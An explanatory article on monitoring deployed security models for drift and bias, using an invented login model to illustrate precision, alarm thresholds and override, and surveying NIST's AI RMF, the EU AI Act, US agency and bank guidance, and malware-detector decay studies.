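# Monitoring autonomous security models for drift and bias: thresholds, revalidation and human override

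## What is an autonomous security model, and why watch it after launch?

An autonomous security model is a statistical model whose output triggers a protective action before a person reviews the case. It takes in data about a file, login, payment or face, estimates how likely the case is to be hostile, and blocks, quarantines, suspends or flags it if the estimate is high enough. Engineers build most of these models with machine learning, fitting them to past cases known to be hostile or harmless instead of writing every rule by hand.

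The older kinds guard computers and networks. A malware detector inspects files and can quarantine them by moving them to where they cannot run. An intrusion detector looks for signs of a break-in in network traffic and behaviour. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature, for example, can disable a user's account or cut a device off from the network during an attack. Mail services quarantine messages that look like phishing. Bot filters screen requests to websites. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for other firms' sites, describes a model that scores every request for signs of automation, and site owners write rules that block requests based on the score.

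Login and payment models estimate whether the person using an account or card is its owner. Face recognition systems compare camera images with a watchlist. They only flag matches, but a guard may stop someone because of a flag. The newest kind is the language-model agent, which is built on the technology behind chatbots. It can work through security alerts, look up evidence, and close an alert or isolate a machine.

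Autonomous security models act without human review mainly because they have to act fast. Radar, the fraud model of the payments company Stripe, has less than 100 milliseconds to approve or refuse a payment, according to Stripe's *How we built it* (2023), which is too short for a person to review it. The automatic response need not be harsh. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, an administrator can have risky sign-ins blocked or have the user asked for a second proof of identity. A user who supplies it gets in without an administrator's help, so a mistaken flag delays a legitimate user by a few seconds instead of a morning.

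### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of these models produce a score that rises with the estimated risk, though some scales run the other way. The decision threshold is the score above which the model acts. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar scores payments from 0 to 99, and by default Stripe treats 65 and above as elevated risk and 75 and above as high risk. It blocks high-risk payments and lets the others through. Some plans also let businesses send elevated-risk payments to a human review queue. Wherever the threshold is set, lowering it catches more fraud but also refuses more honest customers.

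To know whether an action was right, the operator needs a label, meaning the true answer (hostile or harmless) that someone later establishes for the case. This can take a long time. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* points out that a merchant often learns only after weeks that a customer has disputed a payment.

Once cases have been labelled as hostile or harmless, three measures describe how well the model works. The detection rate is the share of hostile cases that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it acts against. Precision is the share of its actions that are against hostile cases. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, but the two can differ greatly for the same model on the same day.

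### The login model

An invented example shows how different. Suppose a company has a model that scores 100,000 logins a day and can suspend accounts; call it the login model. Of those logins, 100 are hostile, made by someone with a stolen password, and the other 99,900 are harmless. The detection rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. (For simplicity, every login comes from a different user.)

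The model suspends 90 attackers and misses 10. It also suspends 0.1% of 99,900 harmless users, which is about 100 people. Of the roughly 190 suspensions a day, only 90 are correct, a precision of about 47%. Even with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, more than half of the people the model suspends have done nothing wrong.

The reason is that harmless logins outnumber hostile ones by almost a thousand to one. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of cases that are hostile), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

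precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless *f* is tiny too. Axelsson (1999) argued from this, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector, rather than the ability to spot attacks. The login model supports this argument, since a perfect detection rate would raise its precision only from 47% to 50%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 64%.

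The invented base rate and false positive rate match Stripe's figures. Stripe put fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and said that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is close to useless at such base rates. A model that never suspended anybody would be right about 99.9% of logins, slightly more than the login model's 99.89%.

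Two things can go wrong with the login model after launch, and they look quite unlike each other from the operator's chair.

| | Attackers suspended | Attackers missed | Innocent users suspended | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| False positive rate doubles to 0.2% | 90 | 10 | 200 | 31% |
| Detection rate falls to 60% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |

If the false positive rate doubles, the help desk hears about it, because another hundred people a day cannot log in. If the detection rate falls to 60%, 40 attackers a day get through unnoticed, and suspensions drop from 190 to 160, which could look like a quiet week. A doubled false positive rate produces about 290 suspensions a day, but so does a healthy model on a day with 211 attacks, so operators need labels to tell the two apart.

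Microsoft says that its attack disruption feature keeps precision at 99% or higher in production, compared with the login model's 47%. To match that while still catching 90 attackers, the login model could suspend no more than about one innocent user a day, which would require a false positive rate over a hundred times lower than its current one. To reach high precision, Microsoft's feature acts on incidents pieced together from many signals instead of on single events. It probably misses attacks that never gather enough signals to trigger an action, and Microsoft gives no detection rate alongside the 99%. Microsoft also relies partly on machine learning to classify hits as true or false, so the 99% is not based on independent labels alone.

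### What changes after launch

A model can pass every test before launch and still go wrong. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, note that developers mostly run such tests in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Security models also face attackers who study the defences and change their methods. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their malware to public detection tools. Over time, the files a detector must classify therefore look less and less like the ones it was trained on.

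This is called drift, and there are two kinds. Data drift is a change in the model's inputs. For example, if the company using the login model opens an office in Lisbon, the model starts receiving logins from Portugal, where there were none before. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, which makes old patterns misleading. If attackers start routing their logins through home broadband connections in the victim's city, a familiar location no longer suggests that a login is legitimate, even though the mix of locations may hardly have changed.

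Writers on security do not use the terms consistently. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses concept drift in the strict sense just given, while *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) applies it to any change in the statistical properties of the data that can affect performance. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, classes nearly everything as data drift. One of its examples, a feed that switches from miles to kilometres, fits that label. Another is a merger after which ordinary staff open files they never used to open, so that normal work resembles an attack. That is concept drift in the strict sense, since the same behaviour now has a different true answer. The distinction matters because a comparison of inputs may reveal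 data drift but miss concept drift.

Bias in a security model is a systematic difference in error rates between groups of people or cases. A model can be biased even when its average error rate is low. If 10,000 of the harmless logins come from staff abroad, and those staff receive 50 of the 100 wrong suspensions, their false positive rate is 0.5%, about nine times everyone else's, while the overall rate is still 0.1%.

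### The monitoring loop

Monitoring starts before launch with a baseline, which is the performance and data recorded at validation. For the login model, the baseline would include the 90% and 0.1% rates, the same two rates for each group of users that matters, and a description of the inputs, such as the share of logins from new devices or from abroad. After launch, the operator measures the same quantities at regular intervals, using the same definitions, and compares them with the baseline.

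The operator must respond if a measure crosses its alarm threshold. This threshold applies to the model as a whole, unlike the decision threshold, which applies to a single login. An operator might set the alarm at a false positive rate of 0.15%. Choosing the rate takes some care because chance alone would move the daily count of wrong suspensions between roughly 80 and 120.

Next someone has to find the cause. A doubled false positive rate could come from a broken data feed, a real change in how people work, an attacker tampering with the data, or a mistake in the labels. *AI Data Security* gives a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change an attack on the model.

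While the search goes on, the operator can restrict the model by raising the decision threshold or by replacing suspension with a request for a second proof of identity. The operator can also switch the model off and use a fallback, a simpler rule or process such as asking for that second proof at every login from a new device. Human override is a person's power to stop, reverse or replace the model's action, in one case or across the whole system. It includes both restricting the model and reinstating a single suspended user.

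If the model needs a repair, engineers retrain it or roll it back to an earlier version. It then goes through revalidation, a new, documented test of whether it is still fit for its purpose. If it passes, it regains its full powers, the new results become its baseline, and the loop begins again. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on the European Union's public code site, describes much the same sequence, including a safe backup model to run while the main one is offline.

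The early steps of the loop seem to be harder in practice than they look in the diagram. NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and Rao and colleagues quote participants who asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all. Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. These remarks come from workshop notes, mostly about generative AI, so they cannot show how many security teams lack a baseline.

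### How a wrong action does damage before anyone notices

An autonomous model's mistake takes effect at once and repeats for every similar case, whereas a mistake by a model that only advises has no effect until a person acts on it.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows how fast this can happen. Its bot model depends on a file listing the request traits it uses, which Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to its whole network. Nobody touched the model itself, but at 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 traits (the model normally used about 60). Cloudflare's newer proxy software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules that blocked bots would have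 seen what Cloudflare calls "large numbers of false positives".

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers' traffic, but fixing it took another three hours. Good and bad versions of the file alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page happened to go down at the same time, and staff suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one running across the network by 14:30. The abrupt change had an innocent cause, which is a reason to treat the rule of thumb about drift and attacks with caution. Cloudflare gives no count of wrongly blocked visitors, and the crashes were the more visible part of the outage, so the case is better evidence about speed than about how much harm the false scores did.

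Mistakes that are harder to notice can last longer. Email errors are hard to notice because the sender assumes that the message arrived and the recipient does not know to look for it. In April 2025 a Microsoft machine-learning model marked legitimate emails as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe, for just over two days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. A day after that error ended, a model began to do the same to messages from Gmail accounts, and BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) dates the fix to the beginning of May. On 5 February 2026 Microsoft's mail service began quarantining legitimate messages as phishing, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that recovery was still incomplete on the 11th. An updated detection rule caused that error, not a learned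 model, but the effect on users was the same.

Microsoft lets security staff undo every action that its attack disruption feature takes, but this limits the harm only after somebody spots the error. If the login model's false positive rate doubled just after a weekly check, it would lock out 700 additional innocent users before the next check. If its detection rate fell to 60% instead, 210 additional attackers would get into accounts over the same week, and complaints from locked-out users would not reveal them.

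## What do NIST's framework and regulators ask for?

The login model's operator has to decide largely alone how often to check it and how many locked-out users are too many. In the United States, the usual starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0), which NIST published in 2023. The framework is voluntary, covers all kinds of AI systems, and specifies no error rates or deadlines. Binding rules exist in the European Union and for US federal agencies, but they cover fewer security models than one might expect.

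### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 outcomes expected of an organisation that handles AI risk well, grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. Map covers context, such as the system's purpose, whom it affects and the consequences of its mistakes. Measure covers testing and tracking, before launch and regularly afterwards. Manage covers how people act on the results, which can include switching the system off.

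NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first and then start on Map, but it allows any order and wants the whole cycle to repeat. The monitoring loop falls mostly under Measure and Manage, but its alarm thresholds depend on decisions made under Govern and Map. Engineers who start by building a dashboard can easily skip those decisions.

### What the outcomes mean for the login model

Eleven of the 72 outcomes relate most directly to monitoring and override. The table shows what each one means for the company that runs the login model. NIST leaves job titles to each organisation, so the owners in the last column are one sensible arrangement.

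| Outcome | What it means for the login model | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.3, MAP 1.5 (risk tolerance) | Decide, and write down, how many wrong suspensions and missed attackers a day the company will accept | Executive committee, advised by the head of security |
| GOVERN 1.5 (periodic review) | Fix how often someone checks that the monitoring itself works | Risk manager |
| GOVERN 2.1 (roles) | List who watches the measures, who receives an alarm and who decides what to do | Head of security |
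| GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5 (human oversight) | Define what the help desk and the night shift may reverse on their own authority, and check that they can | Head of security operations |
| MEASURE 2.4 (production monitoring) | Track the live model's behaviour and error rates | Engineers who run the model |
| MEASURE 2.11 (fairness and bias) | Compare error rates between groups, such as staff at home and abroad | An analyst from outside the engineering team |
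| MEASURE 3.1 (risk tracking) | Keep a list of known and newly found risks, and compare actual with intended performance | Risk manager |
| MANAGE 2.4 (deactivation) | Build a switch to the fallback and name who may use it at any hour | Security lead on duty |
| MANAGE 4.1 (monitoring plan) | Let suspended users appeal and the help desk reinstate them; plan for incidents, recovery and retirement | Product owner, with the help desk |

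Risk tolerance comes first because other outcomes refer back to it. Under MEASURE 2.6, for example, the organisation has to show that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance. The login model needs two limits because it makes two kinds of error. The executives might accept at most 150 wrong suspensions and 20 missed attackers a day, which means a false positive rate of at most 0.15% and a detection rate of at least 80%. A committee can debate these limits more usefully as people per day than as percentages.

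NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions to go with the framework. In the chapter on *Manage*, the framework's fourth function, NIST advises organisations to review their risk tolerances regularly and adjust them based on what monitoring finds. This is reasonable, but it allows a company whose model starts locking out 250 innocent users a day to raise its limit to 300 instead of fixing the model. NIST addresses this through documentation. If the company dates and explains each change to the tolerance, a later reviewer can at least see that it raised the limit after exceeding it.

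GOVERN 1.5 covers periodic review of the risk management process and its results, while MEASURE 2.4 covers the model in production. The company therefore needs two schedules, perhaps a weekly check of the login model's error rates and a quarterly check of whether those weekly checks happen and catch anything. NIST doesn't specify either interval, but less frequent model checks would let more errors accumulate. A doubled false positive rate could cause 700 additional wrong suspensions between weekly checks, about 3,000 between monthly checks and about 9,000 between quarterly ones.

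The Measure outcomes are loosely worded. MEASURE 2.4 calls for organisations to monitor a system's "functionality and behavior" in production. A dashboard showing only the daily number of suspensions would arguably satisfy it, although that number alone cannot show whether the model is failing. MEASURE 3.1 also covers actual performance, which for a security model means finding out who was really hostile. Where nobody can find out, MEASURE 1.1 calls for the organisation to document the risks it cannot measure, such as the attackers the login model fails to detect.

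In MEASURE 2.11, NIST asks the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. It does not specify which groups to compare, which error rate to use or how large a difference is acceptable. If the analyst reports that the login model wrongly suspends staff abroad nine times as often as everyone else, the company has met MEASURE 2.11, even if nothing changes for those staff. The organisation decides whether to act on the report under the Manage function, where it ranks its risks and chooses which to reduce and which to accept.

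MANAGE 2.4 covers the power to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. The company could restrict the login model, turn it off, or let it keep scoring logins without acting on them. MANAGE 2.4 also requires that people understand their responsibilities, which is probably harder to achieve than the technical part. A junior analyst who sees suspensions triple at three in the morning may be able to turn the model off but not dare to, because it might be stopping a real attack. The phrase "inconsistent with intended use" will not help the analyst decide, but a written alarm threshold and a rule on who may act when the model crosses it would help.

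MANAGE 4.1 covers individual cases by including "appeal and override" among the things a monitoring plan should contain. MEASURE 3.3 says the organisation should also use appeals in evaluating the system. When the help desk reinstates a user, for example, it labels that suspension as an error. Appeals don't provide similar labels for users who were wrongly given access, because those users have no reason to appeal.

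### Who should own the limits?

NIST does assign responsibility for decisions about AI risk to a specific level, executive leadership (GOVERN 2.3). This suits the login model, because the people closest to it have conflicting interests. The security team is responsible for break-ins, while the help desk and the locked-out staff deal with wrong suspensions. A head of security who set both limits alone might well accept 500 extra lockouts a day to stop five more attackers. That could be the right decision, but someone who is also responsible for the lost working time should make it.

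Measurement involves a similar conflict, because the engineers who built the model know it best but also have the most reason to conclude that it works well. MEASURE 1.3 therefore calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. In a small company, this may mean borrowing a data analyst from another department for a few days each quarter.

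Responsibility for a model is harder to assign when a company buys it from a vendor. The vendor can see the training data and the internals, while the customer can see which of its users were locked out. MANAGE 3.1 calls for customers to monitor the risks of third-party resources regularly, and GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. For Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, when some traffic falsely received a bot score of zero, such a plan could have been as simple as naming a person with permission to turn off the rule that blocks bots. Customers could then have stopped acting on the false scores, even though they could not repair the file that caused them.

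One of the Playbook's documentation questions, especially relevant to security models, is how the accountable people will deal with changes in accuracy and precision, whether these come from an adversary's attempts to disrupt the system or from unrelated changes in the business. Incident responders often handle attacks, while engineers handle drift. If the login model's precision drops overnight, nobody knows at first whether the cause is an attack or drift, so the company needs one person who is responsible for the problem until the cause is clear.

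### A framework without numbers

Organisations may choose the categories of NIST's framework that suit their needs and resources. NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist and not necessarily an ordered set of steps. None of the framework's 72 outcomes contains a numerical threshold.

Two companies running the login model could monitor it very differently and both truthfully state that they follow the AI RMF. One might set its alarm at a false positive rate of 0.15%, check every week and break the results down by group. The other might set its alarm at 1% and check once a year. At a rate just below 1%, the second company's model would suspend almost 1,000 innocent users a day along with the 90 attackers, a precision of about 8%, without triggering the alarm. That company could still have determined and documented its risk tolerance, assigned roles and chosen a review frequency.

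Leaving the numbers out makes sense because the acceptable error rate depends on what the model does. If the model required a second proof of identity instead of suspending accounts, a false positive rate of 1% would delay each affected user by a few seconds, and many companies would accept that. A national threshold strict enough for suspensions would be needlessly strict for such a model. But without set numbers, a vendor's or employer's statement that it follows the framework reveals almost nothing about how well its model works. A customer, auditor or works council has to ask for the tolerance, the alarm thresholds and the latest measurements.

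### What practitioners still lack

An organisation that tries to fill in the numbers will find little to copy. For their March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues combined the three NIST workshops, held in April and May 2025, with a review of 87 papers that either described monitoring in real use or proposed ways of doing it. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' comments into themes, separating gaps (areas that lack research or attention) from barriers (known obstacles).

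On whether a system still works as intended, they list baselines and thresholds as a gap, and detecting drift and obtaining high-quality ground truth (reliable labels) as barriers. These problems compound one another. Better guidance could help the login model's operator choose an alarm threshold for the false positive rate, but the alarm can never go off unless someone establishes which suspended users were innocent. Agreement on thresholds would therefore do little for security models unless the supply of labels also improved.

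Participants also complained that they had no standards for judging monitoring and could not tell which commercial tools had been assessed. But the paper lists monitoring's dependence on the use case as a separate barrier, which supports NIST's decision to leave the numbers out. Operators of conventional classifiers are probably better placed than most of the participants were, because engineers have had tools for automatically monitoring traditional machine learning for years. Those tools cover only a small part of what needs monitoring in generative AI.

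Some of the participants' open questions sound basic: who should do the monitoring, who was responsible for remedying incidents, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" GOVERN 1.5 and 2.1 call on organisations to make these decisions about roles and frequency. People who work on AI monitoring were still asking about them two years after NIST published the framework, so including the decisions in it had evidently not been enough to get them made.

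Incentives are part of the explanation. Participants mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring, competitive pressure and the difficulty of finding qualified staff. They also brought up Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people have to meet a target for it. If the company judged the login model's engineers on the false positive rate alone, they could quickly improve the figure by raising the decision threshold, but more attackers would get in.

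Later work at NIST has not settled the question of responsibility either. In May 2026 the agency held a workshop with more than 400 participants on incidents involving artificial intelligence, which the US government has officially called "super intelligence" (SI) since Executive Order 14434 of October 2026. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

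### The revision of the framework

The AI RMF is changing for political as well as technical reasons. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

In the 2023 text, the clearest target of the Action Plan's instruction is GOVERN 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risk. GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions, and MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. These three provisions concern who takes part in the work, whereas MEASURE 2.11 concerns whether the system treats people unequally. MEASURE 2.11 contains none of the targeted words, so an editor could follow the instruction exactly and leave the bias outcome unchanged.

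GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that define people's roles in overseeing AI systems. This has little to do with workforce diversity, but it is in the same category, GOVERN 3. If the revisers deleted all of GOVERN 3 without moving this outcome elsewhere, the framework would lose one of its main outcomes on human oversight. That would also weaken MAP 3.5, which calls for oversight processes that follow the policies set under Govern.

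NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. The accompanying diagram still has the four functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Playbook will follow once NIST finishes revising the framework. A company writing its monitoring policy now would do well to spell out each outcome it relies on, since a bare reference to "GOVERN 3.2" may soon point to something else or to nothing. Whatever the final text contains, it is still useful to keep comparing error rates between groups, because this can show that a model works badly for some staff, such as those it keeps locking out when they are abroad.

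### The draft profile for cybersecurity

NIST wrote the AI RMF for AI in general, but a second project is more directly relevant to security models. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft released in December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its voluntary guidance on managing cyber risk, to AI. The draft focuses on protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

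Autonomous security models belong to the second. The opportunities listed in the document include anomaly detection, fraud prevention and automated incident response, including "automated lock down". The document also mentions teams that experiment with several AI agents which identify attacks, act against them and check one another. Organisations will need to keep evaluating whether such capabilities are mature enough for their needs, and the decision to deploy them depends on each organisation's risk tolerance, which the login model's operator sets under MAP 1.5.

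Unlike the AI RMF, the draft proposes a priority of high, moderate or foundational for each of the Cybersecurity Framework's 106 subcategories in each area of focus. The draft describes this as a subjective exercise based on field observations and expert judgement, but a small security team with time for ten improvements could still find it useful. For unequal errors, the team should go back to the AI RMF, which the profile is meant to complement and which covers broader risks such as bias and fairness, as American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* noted.

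Progress has been slow. Megas and colleagues took comments until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later that year. NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but by mid-November it was still reviewing comments on the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. The December 2025 text remains the latest version. NIST is also developing more detailed sets of security controls for predictive AI, which includes the login model, and for agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, already lists ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents.

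### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is law, with fines for those who break it. Its main monitoring duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who markets the system after developing it or having it developed, and the deployer, who uses it.

Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer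 that has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

Much of this resembles the AI RMF, except that it is mandatory. Like NIST, the EU sets no maximum false positive rate. But Article 15 requires the provider's instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, which gives the deployer a published baseline.

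But most of the models in this field fall outside these duties. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a malware detector at a power company would not normally be high-risk, nor would the login model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, which is relevant to payment models. It also exempts biometric checks used only to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

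The EU AI Act classes remote biometric identification, such as face recognition against a watchlist, as high-risk where it does not prohibit it. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A single guard who stops a customer because of an alert would not meet that standard.

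Models that monitor employees are harder to classify. The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A tool that scores staff on how likely they are to steal data has a cybersecurity purpose, but it also closely fits that description. The exclusion in Recital 55 concerns safety components and does not obviously extend to employment. A company that buys such a tool should not assume that it falls outside the high-risk class because it is sold as a security product.

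The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include face recognition and worker monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### US agencies and banks

US federal agencies have had binding instructions for longer. Rao and colleagues cite the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) for the government's continuous monitoring requirements. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor these systems for adverse effects and for changes in the data or the context of use. They must also provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal. If a system does not meet the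 minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless a waiver applies.

Whether the login model counts would depend on where it runs. If it guards an agency's internal email, an employee who is wrongly suspended loses a morning, which is unlikely to qualify. If the same model, with the same false positive rate, guards a website where people claim benefits, a wrong suspension could cut someone off from money they live on, and the agency would struggle to argue that the effect was insignificant.

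Private companies in the United States mostly receive advice, although a regulator can order a single company to monitor its systems, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. Banks have received such advice the longest. The Playbook still cites SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, which told banks to review each model at least once a year and have people independent of its development validate it. SR 11-7 also treated frequent human overrides as a sign that a model might need rebuilding. The login model would have shown this sign from its first day, since the help desk should reverse about 100 of its 190 daily suspensions.

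Newer guidance, SR 26-2, dates from April 2026 and is not enforceable. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it can cover a bank's conventional fraud classifier but not a language-model agent that freezes the same accounts.

A bank remains answerable to its supervisors for losses and wrongly frozen accounts, whatever technology caused them, and excluding agents from unenforceable guidance removes no legal duty. Critics who argue that the exclusion leaves agents ungoverned therefore overstate its legal effect, but their practical objection is stronger. A bank's model-risk staff use guidance of this kind to decide which systems need a validation, an owner and a review date, so an agent outside its scope may get none of these unless someone insists. The AI RMF could fill part of the gap because it covers both classifiers and generative models, but it is voluntary too.

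In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. Such a framework guides examiners and does not by itself create new duties for banks. It can still change what banks do, because a bank that expects an examiner to ask who may switch off a model has a reason to decide that beforehand.

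## Why do security models get worse after deployment, and how fast?

How often a company should check its login model depends on how quickly the model can get worse, and neither NIST nor the EU gives a figure. The best measurements come from malware detection, where researchers have dated files going back more than ten years and can test how a detector would have performed without updates. In the largest of these experiments, such a detector missed about half of the malware two to three years after training, while its false positive rate stayed low.

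### Four causes

Malware can start to look unfamiliar to a detector even when attackers aren't trying to evade it. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) draws on earlier research to separate the reasons malware changes: attackers fix bugs and add functions, the compilers and libraries they use get updated, and they pack or encrypt files to escape detection. Similarly, if attackers switched to a new automation tool simply because it was faster, the login model could lose a clue it relied on, even though they hadn't meant to hide it.

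The protected organisation changes too. Suppose it switches to a new supplier for remote access, and 5,000 harmless logins a day now seem to come from a data centre abroad. If the model suspends 2% of them, that affects 100 people a day and roughly doubles the number of wrong suspensions. Changes within the organisation mostly raise the false positive rate, so they are much more likely to reach the help desk than changes in attackers' behaviour, which mostly lower the detection rate.

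Sometimes a model gets worse because its data pipeline has broken, even though neither side has changed. If the location lookup service fails, the login model receives "unknown country" for everybody. Retraining would be the wrong fix, because the new model would learn from the faulty data to ignore location.

The model's actions can also change the data it later learns from. Say that 80 of the 100 innocent people suspended each day complain and get their accounts back, while the other 20 are contractors who rarely log in and don't complain. If the company treats every unchallenged suspension as a confirmed attack, it adds 110 "hostile" examples to the training data each day, 20 of them wrong. The next version of the model learns that contractors look like attackers and suspends more of them. This can happen without any change outside the company, and each round of retraining can make it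 worse.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

These causes work at different speeds. The switch of remote-access supplier causes sudden drift, because the login data change from one day to the next. A new attack tool that spreads between criminal groups over several months causes gradual drift. Drift can also recur, as when 300 salespeople fly to the same conference every January and log in from hotels.

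*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect, whereas the other two types require some memory of earlier data. In the login model, for example, chance alone moves wrong suspensions between about 80 and 120 a day, so a true figure rising by one a day would stay inside that range for almost three weeks. Someone who compared each week only with the week before would see the daily figure rise by seven and dismiss it as chance. They would notice the drift sooner if they compared each week with the baseline.

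Recurring drift makes it hard to choose when to retrain. Suppose the sales team logs in from a hotel during a conference every January. A model retrained during the conference may learn to treat hotel logins as normal, which helps an attacker in February. If the model is instead retrained in the summer, it may lose the conference pattern and lock out the sales team the next January.

### Why random tests flatter a detector

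Before 2019, published malware detectors often looked close to perfect. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that much of this came from how researchers tested them. The usual method was to shuffle all the files, train on one part and test on the rest. But malware comes in families of closely related files, and after shuffling, nearly every family has at least one member in the training data. The test therefore includes few unfamiliar families, whereas a detector in use would meet families that did not exist when it was trained.

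Pendlebury and colleagues tested two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. With apps from all years shuffled together, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

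F1 doesn't show an operator which kind of error has increased. The login model starts with an F1 of 0.62. F1 falls to 0.46 if the false positive rate doubles, which locks out a hundred more staff, but it also falls to 0.46 if the detection rate drops to 60%, which lets in thirty more attackers.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test of a malware detector. All training files must be older than all test files. Malware and harmless files must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old files from new ones. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, because too large a share inflates precision. MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from data that were 86% malware.

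They also introduced a measure called area under time, which averages a score over a series of *N* periods, usually months:

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) · Σ (*f*<sub>k</sub> + *f*<sub>k+1</sub>) / 2, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f*<sub>k</sub> is the score (such as F1) in month *k*, and a detector that stays perfect gets 1. This measure made it possible to compare detectors over time, and it changed the ranking of the three that were tested. MaMaDroid had the best published score but came last, while a neural network came first with 0.64. Because the measure is an average, it doesn't show how the score changed during the period. A detector that stays at 0.65 for two years gets the same result as one that falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.35, although only the second needs replacing urgently.

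### How fast malware detectors decay

Later studies covered longer periods. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 Android apps and four years of testing. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) assembled just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, which had no usable data. *Trident* followed Windows programs for a year.

| Files and detector | Trained on | Starting F1 | F1 later |
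|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Drebin | 2014 | 0.91 | 0.58 over 2015–16 |
| Android, Drebin, larger collection | 2014 | 0.85 | 0.47 over 2015–18 |
| Android, LightGBM (decision trees) | 2013–14 | 0.97 | 0.59 over 2016–17; 0.47 over 2018–25 |
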